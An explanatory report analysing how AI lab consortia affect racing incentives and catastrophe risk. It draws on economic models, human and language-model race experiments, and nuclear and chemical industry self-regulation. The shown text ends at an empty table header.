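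Delay lets a lab learn more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In Gan's baseline the first effect is larger, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan measures danger as hazard, which adds up over the period. A total hazard of *H* gives a 1 − *e*^(−*H*) chance of catastrophe, so the baseline total of 1.39 corresponds to 75%.

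Let *V* be the hazard that a lab would save by taking a month longer, or add by arriving a month sooner. There are *N* equal labs, and each discounts future profits at a rate *r* per month. Whoever wins the commercial contest gets a prize, and every surviving lab has some value even without it. The prize makes up a fraction *π* of the industry's total value. A lab that gets a month ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by *e*^*κ*, so *κ* measures how much a head start matters. Gan's derivation then goes as follows:

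1. A lab that arrives a month sooner adds *V* to the hazard of its own project. Each project carries one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so total hazard rises by *V*/*N*.
2. The lab gets its profits a month earlier, which is worth *r*.
3. Its chance of winning the prize, which was 1/*N*, rises by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of everything the lab can expect to earn, that gain is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
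4. The lab keeps speeding up until the extra hazard cancels the two gains, at which point *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule moved every lab together, the hurdle would be only *r*, because the labs would count all the added hazard and none would gain on the others.

Racing labs therefore have two extra reasons to hurry. The first is the hazard externality, which adds (*N* − 1)*r*. Each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard it adds but gets the whole benefit of early profits, so it behaves as if those profits mattered *N* times as much. The second is the contest, which adds *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. A lab that arrives early takes customers from the others, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from that part of the race.

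In Gan's baseline, *r* is 0.25% a month and *κ* is 0.075. At that *κ*, a lab with a one-year lead over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. With three labs, the prize is half of the industry's value. The table gives the hurdle and its parts in percent a month. Gan reports the totals for two, three and four labs, and the other entries follow from the formula.

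| Labs | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Hurdle | Share of computing power in research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 81% |

Three racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research, and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

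The contest seems to matter far more than the hazard externality, but the size of its contribution follows largely from an assumption. Gan assumes that three racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chooses *κ* to match. Discounting and the hazard externality add up to only 0.75% a month, so the contest must account for the remaining 7.5%.

The two forces also reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard will take larger risks to win the prize. If labs stopped competing for the prize but still ignored the hazard they imposed on others, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If they counted all the hazard from their own research but still competed, it would fall to 33%. Ending the competition therefore closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it happens before labs start counting all that hazard, and 39% if it happens afterward.

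### Five rivals become three, or two become three

If three of five evenly matched labs merge their efforts, three racers remain. By Gan's figures, the risk falls from 81% to 75% and the takeoff lasts 18 months instead of 14.6. If there are only two serious labs and a group of laggards catches up to become the third, the risk rises from 53% to 75% and the takeoff shortens from 27.7 months to 18.

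Both races end with three labs at 75%, so the consortium's effect depends on how many rivals there were before. In this model, laggards with no realistic chance of winning don't count as rivals, however many there are, until a consortium brings them level with the leaders. Adding a third rival also does more harm than adding a fifth. With four or five labs, each already puts everything into research except the 5% that must go to safety, so a merger that reduced five labs to four would change nothing.

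In late 2026, a successful consortium would be the third rival if only Anthropic and OpenAI count as leaders. If Google counts too, the consortium would be the fourth, and the increase would be 6 points instead of 22, by Gan's figures. Today's consortia have few racers to remove because their members are behind the leaders. So if these consortia catch up, they are more likely to add a racer than to remove one, and if they don't, the number of racers stays the same.

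The percentages deserve little trust, because Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them as examples and reports high uncertainty about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also tries a 25% baseline. Three labs then race at a 25% risk, compared with 3.8% under a common rule, and their hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the contest then explains 44% of the gap instead of 65%.

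Gan reports the 25% case only for three labs. But hazard at any given pace is almost exactly proportional to the baseline total, so scaling it down gives estimates for the other cases of about 15% risk for two labs and 29% for five. As before, going from five labs to three would lower the risk, here by about 4 percentage points, and going from two to three would raise it, by about 10. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites are lower still, at 5 to 10%.

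Another limitation matters more for consortia. Each lab in the model has a fixed amount of computing power, so reducing the number of labs from five to three also removes two labs' computers, whereas a consortium would keep its members' computers. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability. By the same formula, a merged lab with three times the computing power would finish its takeoff in 12.5 months instead of 18 if it kept putting half into research. It might choose to do less research, but the merger would still leave one racer able to go much faster.

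The result for five labs also depends on how hazard is divided among projects. Gan normally holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given pace, so each project becomes less dangerous as labs join. In a variant where every project adds its own fixed amount of hazard, each lab's hurdle is highest with three labs. With either two or five labs, the hurdle is about 7.5% a month, which corresponds to putting roughly a third of computing power into research.

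Each lab in a five-lab race is therefore more careful than each lab in a three-lab race, but five labs create more chances of disaster. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives a total risk of about 87% for five labs, 75% for three and 55% for two. Merging five labs into three would lower the total risk even though each remaining lab would be less careful.

The number of rivals also affects whether other labs slow down when one does. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. At the baseline prize, a small slowdown by one of two labs leads the other to slow down too. With three labs, the rivals don't react, and with four or more, they have a reason to speed up, if they can.

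A large slowdown has more effect. If one of three labs cut its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what would result if all three labs made the same cut.

### A model in which two rivals are the worst case

Polborn reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), a year before co-writing the model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the earlier model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond an unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest player's restrictions determine whether that happens.

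All players end up equally reckless, because a player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. How reckless they all become depends only on the player that values winning most, since that player has the strongest reason to take more risk.

In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions. If *v* is the value of winning relative to the harm from a catastrophe, and *α* measures how strongly the contest favors the most powerful technology, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

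1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)*αv*)].

Polborn sets *v* to 0.1, so the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and uses 3 as one value of *α*. The risk is then 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. The formula only ensures that no player gains from a small increase in recklessness. Ensuring the same for large increases raises the five-player risk to about 4.7%.

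A merger that reduced the number of players from five to three would therefore raise the risk by more than a percentage point, while adding a third rival to two leaders would lower it slightly. In Gan's model, the merger would lower the risk and the third rival would raise it.

The two models differ in what a lab stands to lose. In Polborn's example, making a technology 1% more powerful raises a player's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points when there are two players, but by only 0.48 when there are five. The harm to that player from a catastrophe hardly changes, because dying is equally bad however many others die. With more players, recklessness therefore brings a smaller gain for nearly the same loss. In Gan's model, a lab loses its business in a catastrophe, and that business is worth less when more labs compete for the prize, so a lab in a crowded market has less to lose.

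Polborn's assumption fits executives who fear for their own lives, and Gan's fits firms that consider only profits. The models also differ in what makes an industry dangerous. Reducing the number of projects does little good if the danger comes mainly from the most reckless one, but it improves safety if every project could cause its own disaster. The second case seems more realistic for AI, because two labs with the same safety standards can still make different mistakes. This favors Gan's conclusion about mergers.

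Polborn's model suggests that it matters who joins a consortium. If the most reckless firm joined and its partners restrained it, every rival could be more careful. But if a group of laggards wanted to win more than anyone else did, perhaps because their governments saw AI as a matter of national independence, the leaders would match its recklessness. The model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, so a safer outcome depends on the players expecting restraint from one another.

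### What happens when firms share their findings?

Members of a consortium can share research without merging. Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. All labs then work from the same frontier, and both extra reasons to hurry disappear. No lab can get ahead, so working faster doesn't improve its odds of winning. Each lab's research also raises the hazard they all share in the same proportion as it brings forward everyone's profits.

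If one lab adds a little research, the common frontier moves by 1/*N* of that amount. The changes in hazard and arrival time are both scaled by 1/*N*, so that factor cancels and the lab's hurdle is *r*, as it would be under a common rule. In the baseline, the labs would cut their average research from 50% to 0.06% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

Gan points out that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal in three ways: labs may publish late and keep a head start in the meantime, they may keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A catch-up consortium has all these problems, since its members usually keep some work private and the leaders are outside the group.

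Gan's steps can be extended to a group of *m* labs that share everything with one another while the other *N* − *m* share nothing. A member's research now moves the frontier of all *m* labs, so the member counts *m* times as much of the hazard. It can no longer gain on the other members, only on the outsiders. When all the labs are level, each member's hurdle is

[*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − *m*)*π*] / *m*.

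The following is an inference from Gan's model, not a result Gan reports. If three of five evenly matched labs share their findings, each member's hurdle falls from 12.5% to about 2.3% a month, of which 1.9 percentage points come from competition with the two outsiders. The outsiders' hurdle stays at 12.5% at first. If all five labs shared, everyone's hurdle would be 0.25%. Sharing within a group can therefore make its members much more willing to slow down while doing little to slow the leaders.

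But the extension leaves out the speedup that laggards hope to get from pooling. Gan assumes that the labs' shared frontier advances with their average research effort, not their total, so labs that share progress no faster than a single lab would. If pooling speeds them up, they might become a new rival to the leaders even while each has less reason to hurry.

Sharing only safety findings would leave the contest as it was. Gan considers what happens if safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs didn't change their behavior, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Going faster thus uses up about a quarter of the benefit. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the labs' incentive to race unchanged too, because it deals with safety controls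 and not with speed.

### Similar models and early release

Sharing can also make firms' products more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this similarity can lead firms to release AI too early. In the paper's model, two firms each have a new AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or spend one period testing it. A firm that releases early keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters, if its product turns out to be safe.

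An example with invented numbers shows how similarity matters. A safe product earns 1 per period if its maker has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker 0.85, and each product has a 60% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases a product without testing it then loses 0.11 on average (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.85). Testing reveals every unsafe product, so the firms would earn more in total if both waited for test results.

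Suppose the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%. That advantage of 0.3 matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise there would be no rival to keep out. The outcome depends on how closely the two products' safety is related:

- If the two products are unrelated, the chance that both are safe is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The early release gains 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048, which doesn't make up for the expected loss. A firm whose rival also released early would share the loss and bear only 0.055, but even that is more than the gain. Both firms wait.
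- If the products are identical in safety, both are safe 40% of the time. The gain rises to 0.12, which exceeds the loss of 0.11, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

For gains between 0.055 and 0.11, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Similarity can also delay release. When tests are less reliable, a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to a similar one, so each may wait for the other to go first. The more alike the products are, the more a firm can learn by waiting. Choi and colleagues find that as the risk increases, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally to not releasing at all, which is the right choice at that level of risk. Similarity is therefore most worrying when the risk is moderate and being first brings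 a large advantage.

The model has only two firms and concerns the timing of release, not the pace of research. It applies best to consortium members that build competing products on the same base model, as members of Project Tapestry or the Nemotron coalition might. A flaw in the base model could affect all their products, and if it is safe, each member can expect several rivals to have safe products soon. Members in different markets, such as voice software and coding tools, would have less reason to rush.

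Choi and colleagues suggest limiting similarity and first-mover advantages, though they doubt that policymakers have good ways to do either. A consortium could reduce the advantage of going first by giving all its members the base model at once, but it would have less influence over leaders outside the group. If members distilled a leader's model, their products would probably share more of its strengths and flaws, which could give both the members and the leader more reason to release early.

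## How do leaders and laggards behave when the gap narrows?

In theory, a narrower gap can make a leader either less careful or more willing to slow down. A leader with a close rival has less room for safety work if the first firm to finish takes everything. But a close rival can make it easier to slow down if both firms keep earning until a disaster happens, can see each other's progress, and think racing is dangerous enough. An experiment with human players offers weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind.

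### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

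A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks losing to another team is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. The leader's safety then depends on what the runner-up would do:

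1. The leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only if its own safety is below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skipping safety work.
2. If it wins that way, its AI works with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. It therefore accepts defeat as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

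So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would undercut it.

| Leader's advantage | Safety at enmity 1 | Safety at enmity 0.5 | Safety at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At enmity 1, a consortium that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 also cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.1. The chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%.

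Teams below second place don't affect the result, so a consortium of the third, fourth and fifth teams changes nothing until it overtakes the runner-up. With Anthropic and OpenAI nearly level, the model implies that they already limit each other's safety, and that a consortium in third place would make no difference. If it overtook both by a wide margin, it could even take more safety precautions than they could.

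Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The overall risk of disaster rises the more it depends on the losers' safety work, partly because laggards cut more corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared technology as ways to reduce enmity. But it is the runner-up's enmity toward the leader that limits the leader's safety. Members of a consortium could become friendlier to one another and still dread a victory by OpenAI or Anthropic, especially if they joined to avoid depending on those companies.

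Sharing the winnings would address this more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half, and each team considers a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as one of 0.625, and a leader with an advantage of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of 0.16 instead of 0.1. In this design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so a consortium of laggards couldn't set it up alone.

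### Close rivals and distant ones

Economists have studied a similar question in patent races. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1987) modeled firms that watch and respond to each other's progress. In these models, firms that fall far behind tend to give up, which lets the leader relax, while firms that are nearly level compete hardest.

Extra research helps a firm most when the race is close. Suppose it raises a firm's odds of winning by a tenth. A firm with a 50% chance gains 2.4 percentage points, while a distant laggard with a 5% chance or a secure leader with a 95% chance gains less than half a point. A consortium that turns several distant laggards into one close rival therefore gives both the consortium and the leader a reason to work harder.

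The patent models leave out disasters, so they show how fast firms advance but not how dangerous that speed is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a risk of disaster that grows as the most advanced technology improves. In its model, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

In one example, profits depend partly on market share. A leader whose rival has made no progress would stop after about 1.9 units of progress. Two firms that are level can continue to about 3.5 units, where the risk per unit of time is almost twice as high. A close rival raises the risk here even though neither firm chooses how much safety work to do.

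### When a close rival makes slowing down easier

Two months later, in September 2026, the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, published a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and can resume after a pause. Progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, at a fraction *g* of a racing firm's speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

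Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy they call pacing. The follower races until it ties the leader. The leader may race for a while, but then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Once the firms are tied, they pause together if they are above the safe level, and afterward advance only as fast as safety research does. If they are too far above the safe level, though, they keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting.

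The follower's sprint adds no danger in this model, since the risk depends only on the more capable firm. It also makes the leader more willing to wait, because it shortens the wait.

Whether firms can sustain pacing depends on the risk of disaster. For example, if *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and *g* is one half, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and by 5% when both advance at half speed. Racing together therefore adds 5 points of growth, and both firms prefer it if the risk is lower than that. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up 10 points of growth by slowing to half speed. If the risk is higher than that, a leader is better off slowing down for a while even if its rival won't.

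| Risk of disaster while racing | In the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Under 5% a year | Firms can't sustain pacing, even when level |
| Middle: between the two limits | 5% to 10% a year | Both racing and pacing are stable |
| High: above (1 − *g*)*α* | Over 10% a year | Pacing is stable, and permanent racing is not |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

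Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from one half to three quarters, the limits in the example fall to 2.5% and 5%. A consortium that shared safety research might therefore help, although labs in Gan's model offset part of such an improvement by going faster.

The size of the gap matters too. If the risk is 5.5% a year, the discount rate is 15%, and the leader starts exactly at the safe level, it will slow down for a follower up to about six months behind but keep racing if the follower is further back. Fudenberg and Koh don't report this cutoff, but it follows from their payoff formulas. A leader gives up its advantage by waiting, so it has more to lose when the follower is further behind. In this case, a consortium that cut the gap from a year to three months would make the leader slow down, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

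Before waiting for a consortium to catch up, the leader also needs some confidence that it will slow down once it draws level. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a small gap, racing on is worth 0.345 to the leader. By their formulas, waiting is worth about 0.370 if the rival slows down after catching up, but only 0.340 if it keeps racing. Project Tapestry aims to outperform every other AI model, which gives a leader little reason to expect it to slow down.

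### What rivals know about each other's progress

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so one can race for some time before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival may never close.

However long the delay, pacing fails at low risk and can survive at high risk. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example with *α* at 20%, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about a year if the risk is 5.5% a year, but only two and a half months if the risk is 5.1%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting on its unreleased models.

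A leader also needs to know how fast its rivals are moving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes a follower's calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from its catch-up time, how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. If a follower is six months behind and moves at the leader's old speed, the leader can stop for six months. If joining a consortium doubles the follower's speed, the leader can stop for only three months, even though the lag is still six. The paper's scenario assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so a leader that pauses too long is overtaken by a less careful developer.

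Knowing more about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. One case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues has two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because teams that discover they are close cut back on safety.

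Emery and colleagues find that this ranking of private and public information depends on how decisive a small lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest advantage guarantees victory, but if luck plays a larger part, public information is often safer. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the fiercer competition between those that learn they are close. On this account, revealing a consortium's progress would lead the leaders to compete less while it was far behind and harder once it was close.

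Distrust complicates this further. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. Suppose a firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and measure delays against the average time it takes racing to cause a disaster:

- If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 times that long to reach its rival, two willing firms can still agree to stop on the same day.
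- If news takes between 0.56 and 2.3 times that long, every stable outcome is a race to disaster. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops.
- If news travels faster still, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

Slightly better monitoring can do harm if firms deeply distrust each other. A consortium that publishes its models and plans would help leaders follow its progress, but wouldn't reveal the models the leaders keep private.

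### Do people who fall behind take more risks?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a laggard as tempted to cut corners to catch up, while a frontrunner can pause from a position of strength. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this behavior in people. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 finished the experiment.

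Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

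Only the winner risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time thus had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was 56% in both groups. They also expected a separate test of each player's appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

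The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. In other words, the odds of an unsafe choice were 26% lower for each step ahead. But this pattern depended on what had just happened:

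| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Only the rival unsafe | −8% |
| Only the player unsafe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

The last three rows combine coefficients from the same regression. After making an unsafe choice, players were more likely to make another if they were ahead than if they were behind.

The result also changes with the method. Without an adjustment for each player's first choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler regression that ignored how the factors interact, it was positive (+0.106). Unsafe choices also move a player ahead, so position partly reflects earlier behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causes. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

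Players' tendency to copy their rivals was much clearer. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were 83% higher after a round in which only the rival had done so than after a round in which both had chosen safe development. If companies behave similarly, a consortium might respond more to how carefully the leaders work than to how far ahead they are.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans.

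Falling behind affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development at nearly the same rate in last place (87%) as in the lead (84%).

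Some models may track the race too poorly to determine whether they are behind. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not among the seven they compared with humans. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 37% of those about the current state of the race. The results are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave, but they show how strongly a prompt can change an AI agent's behavior in a race.

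Pham and colleagues also recalculated the main human result and got −0.295 instead of −0.296. They used the same data, so this confirms the arithmetic but adds no new evidence about people.

### Why the theories disagree

The most important difference is whether the race has a finish line. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner takes the whole prize at once, so a leader that lets its rival catch up may end up with nothing. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that waits loses its advantage but keeps earning. The AI market of 2026 looks more like the second case, since the lead changes often and the overtaken companies stay in business. That could change if an AI system began to improve itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

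The hopeful model also assumes that a given amount of progress raises a firm's profits by the same percentage whether its rival is close or far behind, which leaves out the reason close rivals compete hardest in patent races. Fudenberg and Koh show that level firms can sustain pacing under a much wider range of assumptions about profits, as long as pacing together pays better than racing together and each firm immediately sees when the other speeds up. They don't extend this result to a leader deciding whether to wait for a follower, which is the decision a catch-up consortium would affect.

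The models also treat safety work differently. In the pessimistic model, a team gets ahead by doing less of it. In the hopeful model, safety research advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, so a leader under pressure can't cut the share of its effort that goes to safety. The hopeful model can therefore show that a close rival might make slowing down possible, but not whether that rival would also lead firms to spend less on safety.

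Finally, the hopeful model has only two firms, but a successful consortium would face at least two leaders. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their argument for stopping extends to more firms if each can see immediately when another stops. Several companies would then have to consider racing dangerous enough to justify stopping, and trust that the others were willing to stop. Some leaders have publicly called for slower development, but the founding documents of the 2026 consortia give them little reason to expect that their new rivals would slow down after catching up.

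## Do industry groups make safety rules that members follow?

Industry groups readily write safety rules, but members reliably follow them only when someone checks and members face consequences for breaking them. American nuclear plant operators built such a system after 1979. American chemical companies ran their program without one for more than a decade, and it did little to cut pollution. The AI groups of 2026 look more like the chemical program, since none appears to penalize members that break their promises.

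### How a group can enforce its rules

A group has five main tools, and each works only under certain conditions:

- **Entry conditions.** The group admits only companies that meet a safety standard. This changes behavior if companies badly want to join and the group is willing to turn them away. It has less effect once a company is in.
- **Shared tests.** Members run the same tests on their products, so that partners and customers can compare them. Someone other than the developer has to run or repeat the tests, because a company that grades itself can choose conditions that suit it.
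- **Pooled incident reports.** Members tell each other what went wrong. A company that reports a mistake helps its rivals and embarrasses itself, so it needs some protection. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.
- **Peer inspection.** Engineers from other members visit and look for problems. They know where to look, but they need full access, and their findings have to reach someone who can act on them. Competitors have obvious reasons to keep each other out.
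- **Expulsion.** The group removes a member that breaks the rules. The threat works if the member would lose something valuable and the others can manage without it.

Inspection and expulsion strengthen each other. Suppose a company saves *g* by breaking a rule, inspectors catch it with probability *p*, and expulsion would cost it *M*. On financial grounds alone, it follows the rule if

*pM* > *g*.

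If cheating saves a member $10 million and inspectors catch one cheat in five, the threat of expulsion deters cheating only if membership is worth more than $50 million. If inspectors catch half, membership must be worth more than $20 million. If membership is worth nothing, the threat doesn't deter cheating even when inspectors catch every cheat.

Catch-up consortia could enforce safety rules by cutting off members' access to chips, data or a shared model, but the consortia of 2026 have not made access depend on safety.

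### Nuclear operators inspect each other

Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities founded INPO because they believed another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

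About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each nuclear plant with a team that includes engineers from other utilities, then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, so a poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers. It also costs the company money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reinforces both pressures, since it can fine a company or shut down its plant.

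Peer pressure alone did not always get plants to improve. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Rees treats the episode as a turning point, after which utilities took INPO's warnings more seriously.

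American plants improved greatly during these years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, so there are no outsiders to compare with. The regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) link deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in plants' operating performance.

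The system also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, after two decades of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

Most of INPO's founding members were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so a utility gave away little by showing another its methods. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer visiting from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars, so developers would more easily accept outside evaluators than inspectors from a rival.

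### Chemical makers promise to do better

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers responded with a program called Responsible Care, and the American industry's trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept the program's principles and work toward codes of practice on matters such as pollution, worker safety and transport. But companies assessed their own progress, and in the program's first decade the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

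In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and some estimates suggested that members improved more slowly than non-members.

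Using data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. In a separate study of accidents, however, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year.

These results may fit together because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Members would then follow the rules that protected them and neglect those that mainly protected others. If AI companies behave the same way, a voluntary group should do fairly well at preventing embarrassing security failures and badly at reducing the hazard externality, which by definition its members don't consider in their decisions.

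Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four industry programs and found that heavy polluters tended to join those without real sanctions. A company with a poor record gains the most from a respectable label, and without sanctions it risks nothing by joining. Programs willing to expel members could avoid this problem. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

### What AI companies have promised

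AI developers took part in at least five joint safety efforts in 2026:

| Group | Members' commitments | Who checks | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
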